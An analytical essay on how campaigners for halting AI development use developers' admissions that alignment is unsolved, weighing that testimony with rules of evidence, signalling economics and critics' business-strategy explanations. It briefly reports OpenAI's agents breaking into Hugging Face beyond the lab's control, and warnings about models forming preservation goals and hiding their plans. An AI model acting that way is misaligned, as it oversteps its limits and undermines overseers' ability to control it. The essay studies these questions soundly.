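Some advocates quote more carefully. In *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, which ran the October 2025 petition against superintelligence, reproduces a long passage from OpenAI's November 2025 statement. The passage includes OpenAI's remark that the potential benefits are enormous and its suggestion that safety research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down. It also includes OpenAI's statement that nobody should *deploy* superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them.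 A shorter quotation could easily lose the distinction between deploying and developing, which matters because a lab could accept that statement while training a superintelligence in its own data centre.

These omissions mostly make the speakers seem gloomier, or closer to supporting a halt, than they are. None of them turns a reassuring statement into an alarming one. Altman called superhuman AI a grave threat, Amodei thinks there is a substantial chance of disaster, and OpenAI said it had an open problem.

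### Taking the diagnosis and not the remedy

Campaigners can reply that they never claimed the developers as allies. They accept the labs' account of the problem but reject the labs' solution. Similarly, a town council might believe an engineer who says a bridge has cracks, but close the bridge even though she recommended only a lower speed limit.

Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, part of the online supplement to their book. They caution governments against plans that depend on negotiating with the labs. They worry that any plan that needs Sam Altman to say yes is the wrong one, and they expect the right plans to draw loud objections from the heads of AI companies. On this view, the only reason to report a lab leader's preferred remedy is to warn people about it.

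The reply is mostly sound. Knowing how to train a model doesn't give anyone special authority on how much risk the public should bear, and lab leaders have an obvious interest in remedies that let them carry on. But it doesn't excuse every omission. When Sutskever and Leike called alignment tractable in 2023, that was a technical judgement about the problem, so it belongs to the diagnosis, as does Amodei's 75% figure. Campaigners who think these judgements are too hopeful should argue that, rather than leave them out as if they were policy preferences.

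Suspicion of anything a lab accepts is a useful warning against weak deals, but if used as a test, it would count against any halt the labs agreed to, including the agreed capability limits that Altman and Brockman proposed in November 2026. Altman's approval doesn't show whether those limits are any good.

The reply would be less convincing if the case for a halt rested entirely on the developers' word. A campaigner would then have to explain why they are reliable about the danger but not about the prospects of overcoming it. MIRI has less to explain, because it argues for the danger separately. Bensinger and colleagues cite the extinction statement early on, and then make their own case:

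- AI capabilities have no ceiling at the human level. Game-playing AI went from never winning a match against the weakest Go professionals to never losing one against the strongest in about a year.
- Superintelligent AI is very likely to behave as if it has goals.
- Those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones.
- A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.

They add that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert the catastrophe. None of these claims would change if OpenAI said it had been too pessimistic in 2023. In another part of the book's supplement, *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't think any team using anything like modern methods could build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe, which is a much stronger claim than what the labs have admitted.

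These advocates therefore use the admissions as corroboration. The admissions help most with listeners who can't easily judge an argument about machine goals but can understand a chief scientist saying that his field isn't ready. The nonprofits take a similar approach when they write that science and independent experts support the companies' warnings. PauseAI's leaflet relies much more on who has given the warning, which is probably unavoidable in a leaflet.

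### Politicians and officials

Politicians have mostly used the statements to call for measures short of a halt. In June 2023, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that alarm bells over generative AI were "loudest from the developers who designed it", and backed the idea of a global watchdog modelled on the nuclear one. PauseAI then quoted him on its leaflet in support of a pause, though he had backed a watchdog and the developers had wanted more attention to the risk.

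In Congress, Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in January 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a pause on AI development and a ban on superintelligence. These two demands need different evidence. OpenAI's 2023 admission bears directly on a ban because it was only about superintelligence. The September 2026 statements by Pachocki and Amodei are more relevant to a pause on the models that labs are training now, though both men were asking for slower progress, not a stop.

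Neither demand had become national policy by the time the nonprofits went to court. Swenson reported that President Trump had so far encouraged the companies to police themselves, while saying he was open to more guardrails. The Democrats had just won back control of Congress and were stressing the need to regulate AI.

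## How much weight does a developer's testimony deserve?

Campaigners who quote developers usually assume that a company would not admit to a problem unless it were real. People tend to exaggerate their successes and hide their failures, so listeners tend to believe someone who volunteers a failure. That is sensible if the admission goes against the speaker's interests and the speaker is in a position to know whether it is true. Both conditions are open to dispute for AI labs.

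### Two rules of evidence

American courts sometimes act on the same intuition. They generally refuse hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered as proof that what it says is true. *Article VIII. Hearsay*, of the Federal Rules of Evidence (2013), includes an exception for statements against interest (Rule 804(b)(3)). If the speaker is unavailable to testify, a court can admit a statement so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. The committee that drafted the rule assumed that people say things that damage themselves only when they have good reason to think those things are true.

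Courts also admit an opposing party's statement (Rule 801(d)(2)), but for a different reason. Anyone suing a company can quote the company against itself, even if the statement wasn't damaging when the company made it and the company had no firsthand knowledge of the matter. The committee wrote that "no guarantee of trustworthiness is required", because the rule comes from the adversarial nature of a trial, and a company can't reasonably object that it had no chance to cross-examine itself. These statements used to be called "admissions", but the rule-makers dropped the word in 2011 because such a statement may not admit anything. A rules paper on the U.S. Courts website quotes one commentator who called them "among the least trustworthy of all proof admissible at trial", but says this goes too far.

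In the lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, for example, the California Attorney General cites OpenAI's claim that it learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI presumably meant this to explain why it hadn't acted sooner. The attorney general treats it as evidence of "alarming gaps" in the company's safety and monitoring, while dismissing other OpenAI statements as self-serving. He can consistently do both because California's equivalent rule for a party's own statements doesn't require him to vouch for the company's honesty.

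The federal rule also covers what employees say about matters within their job while they still hold it. Hubinger's post saying that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence would probably qualify, because alignment is his job. Coxon's warnings might not, because he was resigning.

Most of the labs' statements could therefore be used against the lab that made them. It is fair to quote OpenAI in an argument with OpenAI, and to ask why anyone should let it build something it says it can't control. But a campaigner who wants to convince a senator that alignment is unsolved needs the statement to be true, so she needs something closer to a statement against interest.

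Many of the best-known quotations don't meet that standard. OpenAI's 2023 sentence appeared in a recruitment notice for researchers, who may well find an unsolved problem attractive. Pachocki wrote that *no* lab had solved alignment well enough, which embarrasses OpenAI's competitors as much as OpenAI. Hubinger comes closest, because he was writing about his own field and his employer, Anthropic, roughly seven weeks before the company's share prospectus became public.

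Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic also told investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks in a prospectus partly so that investors can't sue them later for hiding something, so this warning is less remarkable than it would be in most settings. Leaving it out may have been legally riskier than including it. The warning was also one of a great many. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's risk section at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's.

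The audience also matters in law. The drafting committee noted that a prisoner who confesses to the police and implicates someone else may be trying to win favour, while the same words to an acquaintance would easily count as a statement against his interest. By that reasoning, what lab leaders say privately to colleagues is better evidence than what they tell governments they want something from. Coxon says he heard executives express fear in private. That would be valuable testimony, but the public has it only second hand.

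A confession can also be partly self-serving. Police caught Reginald Harris with 19 kilograms of cocaine in his car, and he admitted carrying it but said it belonged to someone called Williamson. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Williamson v. United States* (1994) that only the parts of the confession that damaged Harris himself gained credibility, not the statements made alongside them. The court observed that mixing falsehood with damaging truth is one of the most effective ways to lie.

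The labs' statements also often mix damaging admissions with advocacy. Sutskever and Leike admitted that OpenAI had no solution but called the problem tractable. Pachocki warned against scaling at full speed but argued that OpenAI had to pursue self-improving AI to stay at the frontier. By the court's reasoning, a reader can give the damaging admissions extra weight and treat the rest as ordinary advocacy. This gives campaigners a principled reason to discount developers' optimism, but not to omit it, since a statement with no special credibility can still be true.

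### Cheap talk and costly signals

Statements can be more or less credible, even though a court must either admit or exclude them. Economists have tried to work out what credibility depends on.

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing directly by sending it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who gives information to a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. In the model, the sender can reveal more when the two want similar things. When their interests partly conflict, the sender gives only a rough answer, in effect naming a range that contains the truth.

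*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) illustrates how incentives affect whether a claim can be trusted with the example of Sally, a job applicant who knows her own ability when her employer doesn't. If able people would enjoy a demanding job and less able people would be miserable in it, Sally has no reason to lie, and the employer can simply ask her. If the demanding job pays more and nobody would mind being bad at it, every applicant will claim to be able, and the employer learns nothing from the claim. Between these extremes, Sally might want to seem slightly better than she is. The employer then can't trust an exact claim from her but can trust a rough one, because exaggerating by a whole category would put her in a job she couldn't do.

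Catastrophe estimates may work in a similar way. A lab leader might want the public to be a bit more worried than he is, perhaps because he wants governments to make his rivals slow down too. Listeners would then learn little more from hearing him say "25%" than from hearing him say "10%". But they could still learn something from hearing him say that the risk is serious, since people might shut his company down if he convinced them that disaster was nearly certain.

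Farrell and Rabin also point out that a listener can always treat cheap talk as noise without contradicting herself. They think this would be absurd when the speaker has no reason to lie, and that sensible listeners start from what the words ordinarily mean and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

Costly actions can be more convincing than talk, but it isn't enough for them to be expensive. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed that a signal distinguishes people only if it costs less for those who have the quality in question. In his example, able workers are worth 2 to an employer and other workers are worth 1. A unit of education costs an able worker 0.5 and anyone else 1. Say the employer pays 2 to people with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everybody else:

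- A less able worker who gets the education ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. He is better off without it, on 1.
- An able worker who gets it ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which beats 1.

Only the able workers get educated, so the employer can identify them even if they learned nothing useful. If education cost everyone the same, able and less able workers would make the same choice, and the employer couldn't tell them apart, however expensive education was.

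Giving up money to speak freely is good evidence that people mean what they say, because someone who privately thought the danger was nonsense would find it much harder to do. Coxon left before his equity vested. Alexander reports that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement clause when he left OpenAI in 2024, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity.

Companies can also send costly signals. The Georgetown University research centre CSET lists several kinds for AI, including public commitments that are embarrassing to break and verification measures that a company has to keep paying for. OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power for alignment was a public commitment, but its vagueness weakened it, because a company loses much less by breaking a promise if nobody can prove that it did.

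### A worked example

A statement is informative to the extent that people who don't believe it are less likely to make it than people who do.

Suppose a listener starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the risk from advanced AI is serious. She also thinks that if it is serious, there is an 80% chance that developers will warn about it. She then needs to know how likely they would be to warn if the risk were *not* serious. Call this probability *q*. Once a warning arrives, Bayes' rule gives her new belief:

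P(serious | warning) = (0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × *q*)

If developers have little to gain from false alarms, *q* might be 0.1, and her belief rises from 20% to 0.16 ÷ 0.24, or about 67%. If warnings help them attract investors or hold back competitors, *q* might be 0.6, and her belief rises only to 0.16 ÷ 0.64, or 25%. At *q* = 0.8 her belief stays at 20%, because developers would be equally likely to give the warning whether or not it was true.

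So two people can start with the same beliefs, hear the same warning and reason correctly, yet one ends up alarmed while the other barely reacts. Their dispute over the developers' motives is a dispute over the value of *q*. If *q* is below 0.2, this listener should now think a serious risk more likely than not.

Anthropic's prospectus is slight evidence for a lower *q*, at least for warnings aimed at the stock market. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot" to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic doesn't seem to expect talk of extinction to attract investors.

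Sincerity doesn't bring *q* down to zero, however. A developer who is frightened of something harmless will warn people just as urgently as one who is right. A critic could accept that Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei believe what they say and still put *q* at 0.4 because he thinks people in their position are prone to this mistake.

The number also varies with the claim. Hubinger has stated that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence. He would be unlikely to write that if Anthropic did have one, because a lab with a convincing plan would want to announce it to reassure regulators, win customers and recruit staff. Even someone who thinks that extinction warnings are good for business should find it hard to believe that a lab is hiding a solution.

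### What developers are in a position to know

Two days after Coxon resigned, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, published *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), which defended Coxon against people attacking his character. Marcus thought that about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic qualified Coxon to testify to what people there commonly think, and he took Hubinger's reply as corroboration. But he doubted that lab staff know much about "how the world works" outside their technical field. He argued that even if a superintelligence wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how this would kill every human, and he had never seen anyone who predicts this explain it with sophistication.

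Marcus is surely right that training neural networks doesn't teach anyone how a conflict between people and machines would go. It's less clear who does know, since generals and historians have studied only wars between people. The same limit applies to reassurances, so Amodei has no more expertise behind his 75% chance that things go really well than behind his 25% chance that they go really badly.

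Developers are very good witnesses on some other points. A lab knows whether it has a method for aligning a superintelligence, or at least whether it has one that its own researchers believe in. It is also easier to know that you lack such a method than that you have one, because nobody can test a method on a superintelligence that doesn't exist. If a lab later announces that it has solved the problem, that claim will deserve more suspicion than its earlier statement that it hadn't. Labs are somewhat less reliable when they speak for each other, as Pachocki did, because competitors may not publish everything.

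Developers are also well placed to report how their models behave in tests, because they run the tests, often on models that nobody outside the company has seen. They are less well placed to say what a model would do outside the tests, and according to Pachocki, they are finding it harder to tell what their models are planning.

Judging whether anyone will find a method *in time* is much harder, because a developer has to predict both how fast AI will improve and how soon alignment researchers will make breakthroughs. Access to unreleased models probably helps a developer predict AI progress over the next few months. It helps much less with predicting alignment breakthroughs, and the record there isn't encouraging, since OpenAI's alignment leaders hoped in 2023 to have the core problems solved by mid-2027. Estimating the probability of extinction is harder still, because it also depends on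 governments, biology, warfare and what goals a superintelligence would have.

Advocates of a halt can rely on the labs for the claim that alignment is unsolved today, but their argument also depends on the premise that superintelligence will probably arrive before a solution. Developers are only slightly better witnesses on that premise than other informed people. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic is not clearly on track is worth taking seriously, but it is a forecast about that premise rather than a report on the current state of alignment.

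### Counting witnesses

Well over a thousand lab employees have signed a letter acknowledging a real risk of losing control. If each had reached that view independently, their agreement would be strong evidence even on cynical assumptions. With *q* at 0.6, one warning raises the listener's belief only from 20% to 25%, but ten independent warnings would raise it to about 82%. If nine of the ten people were repeating the first, the listener's belief would stay at 25%.

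Lab employees' views are far from independent of one another. They study the same models, read the same internal results and talk to each other constantly, so a misleading experiment could mislead all of them. This hardly matters for establishing whether their company has a plan for alignment, which one well-informed person can settle, but it matters much more for judging how dangerous superintelligence would be.

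Many developers also took the job because they were already worried. According to Alexander, Amodei was discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he didn't work in tech. Alexander offers this as evidence that Amodei didn't invent the danger to sell a product, and it is strong evidence. But it also means that Amodei's basic fear didn't come from something he saw while running a lab. A company founded by worried people tends to attract more of them, so many of its staff will report worry in a survey whatever its experiments show.

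Selection also works in the other direction. People who come to think the work is indefensible tend to leave, as Coxon did. Kokotajlo, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, has left OpenAI, so a tally of its employees' views would no longer include his. The staff who remain may be less worried than the full group of people who have worked at a lab.

The net effect of social pressure is just as hard to estimate. When the chief executive talks openly about a 25% chance of disaster, an employee risks little by agreeing with him and might feel naive saying 0.1%. But Coxon says that senior people tone down their fears in public to sound sensible. These effects may partly cancel out, so it would be rash to assume that staff as a group overstate the danger. Even so, staff influence one another, so a thousand signatures represent far fewer than a thousand independent judgements.

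Agreement from outside the industry is therefore stronger evidence than more signatures from inside it. AI researchers in general, most of them academics, give estimates similar to the developers', and Alexander adds that 72% of those surveyed in 2024 wanted safety research to have higher priority. Hinton left Google to campaign about the danger, and Bengio had no tie to a major AI company when he began to do the same. None of these people profits when a lab sounds impressive, so their agreement is good evidence that the worry isn't just marketing.

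Agreement from outside experts is weaker evidence against an honest mistake, because outsiders have read many of the same papers and heard the same arguments. They also can't see a lab's unpublished alignment work, so they have to rely partly on the labs to know whether a method exists. The outside experts don't all agree, either. Yann LeCun says he isn't worried, though Alexander points out that he also runs a $3 billion AI company.

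## Are the warnings a business strategy?

Critics have suggested four ways AI companies gain by warning that their products might kill everyone. The warnings might advertise how powerful the products are, bring in rules that hurt competitors, draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing, or help company leaders compete with one another. Critics often combine these explanations, but each predicts different things, and some could be true even if nobody is lying.

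### Advertising

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Richard Seymour applies it to the labs in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). On this account, a company that says its machine could end the human race is also saying that the machine deserves a huge share of society's resources. The presenter of a Vice podcast on Vinsel's idea admitted that Vice's own technology journalists were often fond of this kind of doom too.

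Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the most persuasive case that the warnings help sell AI. AI is extremely expensive and its business model is still speculative, so investors need a reason to believe that it will change everything. Few things sound more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction. Customers may also reason that AI capable of wiping out civilisation can handle everyday tasks such as email. Serazio thinks the warnings have this effect whether or not anyone intends it. Paris Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, also writes that stories about rogue AI agents generate press and impress potential investors.

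Cal Newport, a computer scientist, calls these warnings "doom trolling" in *Dear AI Companies*. He imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious car companies exist. Ford would never say so, because a truck that catches fire is a worse truck. AI is different because the skill a model needs to break into a computer network is much the same skill that software companies pay for. So a warning about what AI can *do* might well help to sell it.

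Admitting that nobody can control superintelligence is more likely to deter customers than attract them. A bank that wants an AI agent to manage its accounts does not want to hear that the developer has no reliable way to align it. Advertising is therefore a much better explanation for Amodei's fear that a swarm of agents could take over the internet than for Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence. Campaigners need statements like Hubinger's to show that alignment is unsolved.

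If fear sold AI, companies would presumably use it in their advertising, but Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Other businesses that profit from AI would also have reason to issue warnings, but most of their leaders have played down the danger. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI showing up. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train large models, compared the technology to a microwave oven.

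Altman and Amodei also sounded more cheerful for a while as their companies grew. In 2024 Altman wrote an essay about the coming "Intelligence Age" that didn't mention extinction, and Amodei published a long one about how well things could go.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic played down the danger in its prospectus, which it wrote for investors. This weakens one possible defense of the advertising explanation, that a company might frighten investors while reassuring customers. In These Times' *The Superintelligence Racket* notes that Anthropic did go on to hold the largest stock market flotation on record. This is good evidence that investors will tolerate talk of extinction, but not that they will pay extra for it.

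Seymour also has an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He thinks a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. He says researchers speak of its goals because this helps them predict its behaviour, but then mistake these goals for real causes that can produce further goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Bengio, for example, warned in May 2026 about machines with "preservation goals" of their own, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026).

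Seymour is right that describing a model's behaviour as a goal doesn't prove that the behaviour will carry over to new situations. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face whether or not they had goals in his sense. Safety depends on whether a model will keep acting as if it had a harmful goal when its circumstances change. Seymour could refute the warnings by showing that it won't, but not by arguing about marketing.

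### Capturing the regulators

Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the rules that govern them to serve themselves, for example by shutting out competitors. In 2023, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, and Yann LeCun accused the labs of using fear to do this. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, made the same accusation against Anthropic in October 2025.

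The conservative commentator Erick Erickson sets out the argument in detail in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026). His example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and in 40 years never approved a new major carrier. He thinks the compulsory audits that Amodei wants would protect the leading labs in a similar way, because an audit costs much the same whatever the size of the company. If audits cost every developer $20 million a year, they would take 0.04% of the revenue of a company that brings in $50 billion and half the revenue of a start-up that brings in $40 million.

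Under liability for harm, by contrast, a company pays more if its products do more damage. Erickson points out that Amodei doesn't mention liability in his essay. He thinks the rules would hurt Meta most. Meta's open models, which other people can download and run, trail the best closed ones by about four months, and slowing Meta down would help preserve that gap.

Erickson also points to funding. Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, directs donations through a fund that supports the groups behind the first three accounts to amplify Coxon's resignation post. Sacks complained that METR, the evaluator Amodei had suggested, was too closely connected to Anthropic's investors and staff. These ties are good reasons to want evaluators with other funding, but they are weak evidence of a plot, because a rich man who was terrified of AI might also fund both campaigners and the lab he considered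 most careful. Erickson's account of Coxon is one-sided too. He writes that Coxon had spent no more than four months at Anthropic but omits Coxon's more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI, which Marcus mentions.

The economist Alex Tabarrok replied to the capture argument in a September 2026 blog post, *What Regulatory Capture Actually Looks Like*. His co-blogger, Tyler Cowen (2026), agrees in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* that the standard model of capture doesn't apply here. The Civil Aeronautics Board kept out new airlines, but it didn't ask existing ones to stop developing faster planes. Amodei, by contrast, is asking for limits on what his company competes on.

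That doesn't settle the matter, because limits can be profitable. If all the labs agree to improve their models more slowly, each can spend less on training without falling behind the others. Sacks had this in mind when he accused them of wanting to "form a cartel". In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Timothy Carney (2026) rejects the word "capture" for a less flattering reason than Tabarrok and Cowen do. He thinks big business has no need to capture these regulations because it created them.

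The labs' lobbying is better evidence than their essays of whether they want to capture regulation. If they do, we would expect them to support rules they helped write and oppose rules that would burden them more than their competitors.

A halt could also entrench the leading companies, depending on its wording. A law that forbids each company to go beyond its own best model would keep whoever is ahead when it takes effect in the lead, while a single ceiling for everybody would let competitors catch up. Campaigners who want a halt and dislike monopolies should therefore care a lot about which kind of limit a law sets.

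### Distracting from present harms

In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their collaborators on an influential critique of language models responded to the open letter calling for a six-month pause. They objected that it focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored what AI companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking other people's data. Bender still holds this view. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her as saying that companies tell people to "look over here" and never mind the environmental destruction and labour exploitation.

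*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Nicolas Kayser-Bril, 2026) makes the fullest case that the warnings are a business strategy. In December 1953, American tobacco executives met at a New York hotel and decided to respond to evidence against cigarettes by asking for more research. Other industries copied them, and nuclear companies always played down the risk of disaster. AI companies instead talk about enormous future dangers. Kayser-Bril thinks this makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the companies can handle what they have made.

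Kayser-Bril cites a change in what officials said. An American government document from 2016 and a European Commission one from 2021 discussed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. By September 2023, the Commission's president was repeating the labs' extinction statement and, seconds later, praising the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. Kayser-Bril doubts that executives needed a secret meeting to bring this about. He thinks they probably noticed that the story worked and kept telling it.

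The timing is suggestive, but OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between 2021 and 2023, which gave officials another reason to worry about more powerful AI. His evidence of bad faith is also weaker than it looks. He points out that executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 didn't observe it. This is a fair criticism of Elon Musk, who signed the letter calling for it and launched an AI company the same year, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic never signed.

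The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the distraction argument in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of immediate harm or beneficial. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more. This counts against the idea that the public can only worry about one thing at a time. Legislators may still neglect immediate harms if they devote their limited time to extinction.

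If the companies hoped to distract people from the environmental harm of AI, the attempt seems to have gone badly. By November 2026 they faced rising opposition to data centres, according to In These Times, despite two months of highly publicised warnings about extinction.

Branko Marcetic's Jacobin article *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) describes another way talk of powerful AI might do harm now. He argues that exaggerating what AI can do encourages armies and hospitals to use it before it is ready, and makes people who don't know the technology more likely to accept its mistakes. This is plausible for boasts about superhuman ability, but an admission that developers can't reliably control their models should, if anything, make a hospital more careful.

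Distraction can also be unintended. Marcus thinks that constant attention to the end of the world has made AI's present harms worse, although he believes Coxon gave an honest account of what lab staff think. Philip Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He argues that technology companies have spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, and that they now seem to believe it themselves. Journalists then assume that the people making AI must know best. Ball would rather dispute this framing than argue about percentages.

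But Ball also calls the danger a story "imposed by the AI industry itself", which is hard to reconcile with his own examples. He mentions warnings from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who published a book on the subject in 2014, and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Neither ran an AI company, so the industry didn't invent the story, though it may have spread it.

### Rivalry

Cowen thinks that the lab leaders mean what they say and are also competing for power. He bases this partly on a forthcoming book by the journalist Kevin Roose, which describes intense rivalries among Amodei, Altman and Musk. Each believes that he can't trust the others with extremely powerful AI, and that the world would be best off if his own company built it first. Cowen uses "power" to mean the ability to get things done, and doesn't assume that they want to do anything evil with it. He finds it too cynical to think that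 they only want money, since they already have plenty.

This explains why people who fear a technology would hurry to build it, which is hard to explain on the other accounts. A leader who thinks that AI is dangerous and that his rivals are reckless has a reason to warn the public, build faster and support rules that hold the rivals back. In Jacobin, Seymour describes the same reasoning with much less sympathy, saying that the risk becomes the justification for building AI, because evil people will build it if conscientious people don't.

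OpenAI's history fits this well. Its founders created it in 2015 partly to compete with DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. That May, Altman wrote to Musk that people almost certainly couldn't stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. (The email later became public in a lawsuit.)

The rivalry soon spread within OpenAI. Alexander retells a New Yorker story about Page Hedley, a lawyer whom Amodei hired in 2017 to advise the company on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested that OpenAI might prevent a catastrophic arms race by building a coalition of labs, which would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. As Hedley remembers it, Greg Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. So the idea of labs coordinating was not new to Amodei when he called for it in September 2026, just before Anthropic's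 flotation.

Cowen suggests testing his explanation by watching how much computing power the companies buy. He thinks a theory that can't account for this spending has failed, and he wrote that the race to invest in computing power was intensifying despite talk of a pause.

His account applies mainly to the leaders. Hubinger and Coxon had no prospect of personally controlling a superintelligence, so the wish to win explains little about why they spoke. The leaders' own reasoning also depends on the winner being able to control the AI. Cowen says that anyone who treats them as authorities should conclude that who gets powerful AI matters most of all, but if nobody can align a superintelligence, it makes very little difference who builds it.

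A leader could answer that his company will solve alignment in time, or that, unlike a rival, it would stop before it was too late. Either way, the public would have to trust his opinion of himself, and people in a fierce competition tend to think too well of themselves and too badly of their opponents. Rivalry is therefore a good reason to discount what each lab says about its own trustworthiness. There is much less reason to doubt a lab's admission that it has no solution, because the admission weakens its case that it should be the one to win.

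Cowen would like the main companies to end up roughly level and the market to stay competitive. Campaigners for a halt would find this alarming, because evenly matched labs are the least able to slow down.

### Alexander's reply

Alexander calls the advertising, distraction and capture stories "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such plots would be incredibly dumb.

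The survey of AI researchers and the warnings from Hinton and Bengio make it very hard to believe that companies invented the fear to make money. Some of the other people Alexander cites are less independent. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment nonprofit and later gave a 50/50 chance of doom soon after human-level AI. By the time Alexander wrote, Christiano was no longer an outsider, because he had announced his move to OpenAI's nonprofit safety team, though his years outside the company still count toward his independence.

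Alexander also claims that company staff are no more likely to raise the alarm than other experts. He doesn't give comparable figures for the two groups, so the claim goes beyond his evidence.

This argument refutes the claim that advertising or capture *created* the worry. It is weaker against the claim that companies use the worry, because a company can benefit from a sincere professor's warning without having asked for it. It barely weakens the claim that the warnings are a distraction, since an article about Bengio's fears takes up as much newspaper space as one about Altman's. It doesn't affect Cowen's explanation, because he already accepts that the worry is genuine.

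**Warnings from before the companies existed.** The early statements mostly support Alexander, with some qualifications:

- Altman's warning about superhuman machine intelligence dates from February 2015, about ten months before he and his co-founders launched OpenAI. In a second post he called on governments to regulate the technology. But he already ran Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and he was discussing an AI lab with Musk by May.
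- Shane Legg's 2011 estimate doesn't quite fit because he had co-founded DeepMind the year before. His doctoral thesis is a better example. In 2008 he was already urging people to prepare for superintelligent machines well in advance.
- Amodei's discussions in 2013 make him the clearest case. In a 2017 podcast that Alexander quotes, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he said he hoped to get the organisations working on AI to cooperate.

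These dates are strong evidence that the men's views did not originate in advertising or capture. They don't explain why the men speak up when they do, because a person can hold a belief for ten years and mention it mainly when it is useful. On rivalry, the early statements support Cowen, who would expect the fear to come first and the companies to follow.

A company that wanted more publicity could surely have found a safer way to get it than these warnings, which have caused the companies trouble. Nonprofits quoted them in a lawsuit that seeks to stop the development of more capable models. Within days of Coxon's resignation, Senator Sanders had introduced a bill to create a cabinet-level agency to police AI, according to The Alpena News. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* describes founders who seem baffled that the public believed them.

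But companies sometimes adopt bad plans, and one that looked clever in 2023 might have backfired by 2026. Regulatory capture is also less foolish than the others, since it makes sense to ask for rules you can afford if you expect lawmakers to stop there. More importantly, the objection that the plan would be foolish applies only if the warnings are a deliberate plot. Serazio thinks the warnings sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to, Ball thinks the industry believes its own myth, and Cowen's explanation requires only several ambitious people who each think they should win.

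### Sincere or not

A locksmith who says that your front door won't lock may hope to sell you a new lock, and he may also be right. His motive affects how much his word should count, but you have to try the door to find out whether it locks. Serazio likewise accepts that the risks of AI can be real while the companies profit from talking about them.

The critics disagree with the labs mostly about superintelligence itself. Seymour calls malevolent superintelligence a fantasy, and Marx compares it to the plot of a science fiction film. If they are right, there is no catastrophe to prevent, and it hardly matters that nobody has solved alignment. But none of the critics argues that the labs know how to align a superintelligence. So even if all four business explanations were correct, they would barely weaken the claim that alignment is unsolved.

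Some campaigners have tried to find a policy that doesn't depend on what the companies really think. Two days after Amodei published his call for slower progress, the digital rights group Fight for the Future issued a statement by its director, Evan Greer. Fight for the Future's *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) says that the public can't really trust anything these "self-interested billionaires" say, but should believe that the technology is dangerous. Her position suggests a dilemma:

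1. If the leaders are sincere, they are building something that they think could kill everyone, under competitive pressure that they say they can't resist alone.
2. If they are insincere, they are misleading the public about the safety of their own products.
3. Either way, they should not govern themselves.

This is a good argument, and it also holds for Cowen's sincere rivals, because each already thinks the others can't be trusted. The dilemma leaves out the possibility that the leaders are sincere but wrong about the danger. Even then, such poor judgement would be a reason not to let them write the rules.

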